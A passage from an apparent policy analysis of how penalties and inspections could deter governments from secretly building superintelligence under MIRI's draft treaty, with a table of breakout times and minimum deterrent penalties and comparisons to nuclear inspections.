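For the three breakout times considered earlier, again with a discovery rate of 0.5 a year, the penalty has to be at least this large:

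| Breakout time | Chance of discovery in time | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22% | 3.5 times the gain |
| 2 years | 63% | 0.6 times the gain |
| 5 years | 92% | 0.09 times the gain |

A longer breakout time therefore makes others more likely to find the project and lets them deter it with a milder threat. This is a good reason to limit the number of hidden chips even if inspectors can't find all of them.

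The penalty also has to be believable. The main nuclear treaty specifies no punishment for cheating. The IAEA reports serious cases to the UN Security Council, and governments then decide what to do. If rivals acted on only half of the secret projects they discovered, p would fall from 63 to 32 per cent for a two-year project, and the penalty would have to be about 2.2 times the gain.

False alarms weaken deterrence too, because a government that could be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. If an innocent country had a 10 per cent chance of being penalised, the smallest penalty that would deter a two-year project would rise from 0.6 to 0.7 times the gain. The increase is modest, but a country punished unfairly might also leave the agreement.

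The nuclear record is consistent with this reasoning. States avoided cheating at declared sites, where inspectors were likely to catch them, and several cheated at undeclared sites, where they were much less likely to be caught. This pattern does not prove that inspections deterred anyone, since some states may never have wanted a bomb.

Deterrence is least reliable if a government thinks superintelligence would give it permanent control over its rivals. That gain may outweigh any realistic penalty, especially if the government also suspects a rival of cheating and fears losing the race. If its leaders believe superintelligence would probably kill them too, they have little to gain from cheating, and even a modest chance of discovery should be enough to deter them. MIRI's draft agreement would therefore be hardest to enforce against a government that signed it without sharing MIRI's view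 of the danger.
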